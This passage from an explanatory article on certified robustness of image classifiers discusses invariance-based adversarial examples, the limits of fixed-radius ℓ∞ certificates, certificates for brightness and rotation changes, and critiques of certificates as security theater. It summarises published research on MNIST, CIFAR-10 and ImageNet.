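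A network can learn to ignore such changes and still do well on MNIST's test images. The dataset's digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the altered digits would probably never appear in it, however many images it had.

Tramèr and colleagues give a simplified model of this. Suppose the true class is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always 1/2 or −1/2. Another feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but in a tidied dataset its sign matches the class 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₂ then has a certified accuracy of about 99% on that dataset at any radius below 1. But an attacker who changes x₁ by slightly more than 1/2 can change the true class without changing the classifier's output. MNIST has similar features. The number of pixels brighter than 1/2 helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4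 per pixel, although it is presumably of little use for identifying handwritten eights in general.

Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained to be robust at large radii still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

### No single radius prevents both kinds of error

A smaller radius avoids some invariance-based examples but allows more ordinary ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable whenever the distance measure doesn't match people's judgment of which images are alike. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people assign an image x to another class, and let x₂ be the resulting image. Suppose that another image x₁ is farther than ε* from x, but people give it the same label as x.

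- If the certified radius is below ε*, the ball doesn't contain x₁, and the classifier may get x₁ wrong.
- If the radius is ε* or more, the ball contains x₂, and the classifier must get x₂ wrong.

A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither error, so the proof doesn't rule out robust classifiers. It shows that robustness within a ball of a fixed radius isn't enough to produce such a classifier.

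A better distance measure would solve the problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. Suppose that, under some measure, every image x is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With one labelled example per class, we could then classify any image by choosing the class of the nearest example. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define such a measure by setting the distance to 0 for two images of the same class and to 1 otherwise.

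### Moving an edge by one pixel

Some harmless changes also have a large ℓ∞ norm. If a 28 × 28 image has a black left half and a white right half, moving the edge one pixel to the right turns one column of 28 pixels from white to black, so the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1. The picture should keep its label, but the smallest ℓ∞ ball around the original that contains the shifted image also contains every other valid image, so no useful classifier can have a certificate for that ball.

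The problem also occurs at lower contrast. If one side of the edge has a brightness of 0.4 and the other 0.6, the same movement produces a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.2, or 51/255, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

We can't tell whether the label stays the same by counting the changed pixels either. Moving the edge changes 28 pixels, while Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 after only 20 pixels change.

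### Are small radii safe?

A certificate is still useful when no perturbation within its radius can change the true label. Any change in the classifier's answer within such a ball is an error, and the certificate proves that no such change occurs.

For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could gradually turn one class into another. These radii are close to 27/255, where the balls around the closest training images of different classes begin to overlap. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

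Even at radius 8/255, an attack can change what some images appear to show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at this radius. Three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the three people did so with high confidence. The other 727 images failed. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the picture now appeared to show another class, and the rest didn't clearly show anything.

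Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked test images correctly, assuming they made no mistakes on the images that the network got right. Their scaling laws, which predict accuracy from the size of the network and the training set, also level off near 90%. The evidence is limited, since all three people were on the research team and CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise even without an attack. The attack was also designed to fool a network, so a search aimed at people might find more changed labels.

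The effect hardly matters yet for certificates on CIFAR-10. Even if the original labels fit none of the 727 images, certified accuracy at 8/255 should still be able to reach about 93%, while the best networks reach about 40%.

But training for a small radius may make a network perform worse outside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues found that even MNIST networks trained for radii below 0.1 matched human labels less often than an undefended network on the larger alterations. A certificate at 0.1 can therefore be correct for a network that has become worse at detecting real changes at 0.3.

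### Certificates for rotation, shift and brightness

A certificate can limit the parameters of a transformation, such as an angle of rotation, instead of the change to each pixel. Li, Weber and colleagues report in *TSS* that one such transformation, a random brightness change of up to 40%, reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

Their method is a form of randomized smoothing. To certify against brightness changes, it adds a single random amount to all the pixels of each copy, instead of separate noise to every pixel. If an attacker first adds b, and the defence then adds a random amount, the result is the same as adding both at once. The attack therefore only shifts the random amounts by b, and the proof by Cohen and colleagues works as before, but with one number in place of thousands of pixels. If the random amounts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation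 τ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p, the answer stays the same for

$$|b| < \tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With τ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the certificate covers every brightness change up to about 0.47, or 119/255. An ordinary smoothing certificate for an ℓ∞ ball of that radius on ImageNet would need noise with a standard deviation of about 78 on every pixel, because the factor √d is about 388. The brightness certificate avoids this factor because the attacker chooses a single number. (The formula requires that nobody clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 between the two additions.)

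Blurring and shifting an image also add up in this way, at least if reflected parts of the picture fill the gap that a shift leaves. Rotation doesn't, because a program has to estimate pixel values between the old grid points. Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30 degrees once. Li and colleagues therefore certify rotations in another way:

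1. Choose many closely spaced angles in the range, and rotate the image to each.
2. For each rotated image, compute an ordinary smoothing certificate with Gaussian noise on the pixels. The smallest of these ℓ2 radii is R.
3. Bound the greatest ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest of the chosen images. A finer set of sample angles, and a limit on how fast the image can change with the angle, make this bound rigorous.
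4. If the bound is below R and all the answers agree, the answer is the same at every angle in the range.

On ImageNet, they achieved a certified accuracy of 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. This is far from trivial with 1,000 classes, even though rotation changes many pixels by much more than any useful ℓ∞ certificate allows.

These certificates also need a limited range. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a 6 turned 90 degrees one way can be the same picture as a 9 turned 90 degrees the other way. A classifier therefore can't have certificates for both once the range reaches 90 degrees. This is the midpoint argument applied to angles instead of pixel values. Enough added brightness turns every ordinary image file white, and enough blur turns every picture into a uniform patch. Within a suitable range, though, people can usually see that the label hasn't changed,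 as when the camera is tilted by ten degrees in a photo of a car.

### Replacing the ball

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest with no perturbation set. A classifier must tell birds from bicycles, and the attacker may submit any image. An attack succeeds if every human judge agrees that the image clearly shows one of the two and the classifier confidently answers with the other. The classifier may abstain, but it must answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of clean images. A single confident mistake breaks a defence, and a defence that remains unbroken for 90 days wins the main prize.

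The impossibility argument for an unlimited perturbation set doesn't apply here, even though the attacker has no limit. The right answer changes with the picture, so the classifier doesn't have to give the same answer everywhere. But a verifier has no specification to check, because a proof would need an exact mathematical description of every image that clearly shows a bird, and anyone who had that description could use it as the classifier. Surviving for 90 days is the same kind of evidence as any other failed attack.

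Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, would instead start from what real attackers want. They describe most defences against small perturbations as solutions to toy games with no connection to a specific security problem. In one of their examples, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match needs to get past an automated copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, and viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. Nothing limits the streamer to changing each pixel by at most 8/255.

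They distinguish five degrees of freedom for the attacker:

| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can detect | A faint ℓ∞ perturbation |
| Keep the content of a given input | The boxing match |
| Produce an input that doesn't look or sound suspicious | A television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Produce any input with a certain content or function | Malware that still works |
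| Nothing | Any input that causes the error |

Norm balls at best approximate the top row. A limit on patch size describes some attackers better, as does the requirement that adding code can't mislead a malware detector. Most of the other requirements depend on human judgements that no one has a formula for, such as whether a boxing match is still enjoyable. Realistic rules are therefore harder to certify, and researchers who want a proof usually have to settle for a part of the problem they can state exactly, such as a range of angles.

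### What a certificate tells its user

Users may also misunderstand certificates that are correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Someone who runs a classifier on new images doesn't know whether the certified answer is right, and wrong answers can have certificates too. If an attacker pushes an image far enough into the region of a wrong class, the classifier certifies the wrong answer. With randomized smoothing, a wrong class that wins 99% of the votes gets the same radius as a right class would. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend that only trusted users have access to certificates.

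They conclude that a user can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate, which seems too strong. Suppose a received image has a certificate of radius r. If the attacker changed the original by no more than r, the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same answer. So if a certified answer is wrong, either the classifier was already wrong on the original or the attacker changed it by more than r. The certificate is therefore useful to a user who has good reason to believe that attackers can't exceed r.

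Users of ℓ∞ certificates rarely have a reason to assume that an attacker will stay within radius r. An attacker who can change each pixel of an image file by 8/255 can also change it by 20/255. Raising r to 0.4 would cover more attacks, but an edited MNIST image could then show a different digit from the original.

Cullen and colleagues also consider the argument that partial protection is better than none. They accept that a certificate can improve security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and distract them from other safeguards. This is plausible, but the research they cite on how people understand such promises is about data privacy, where companies also advertise mathematical guarantees. They ask researchers to put each radius in context, since a radius of 2 means little to users who don't know whether other images lie within that distance.
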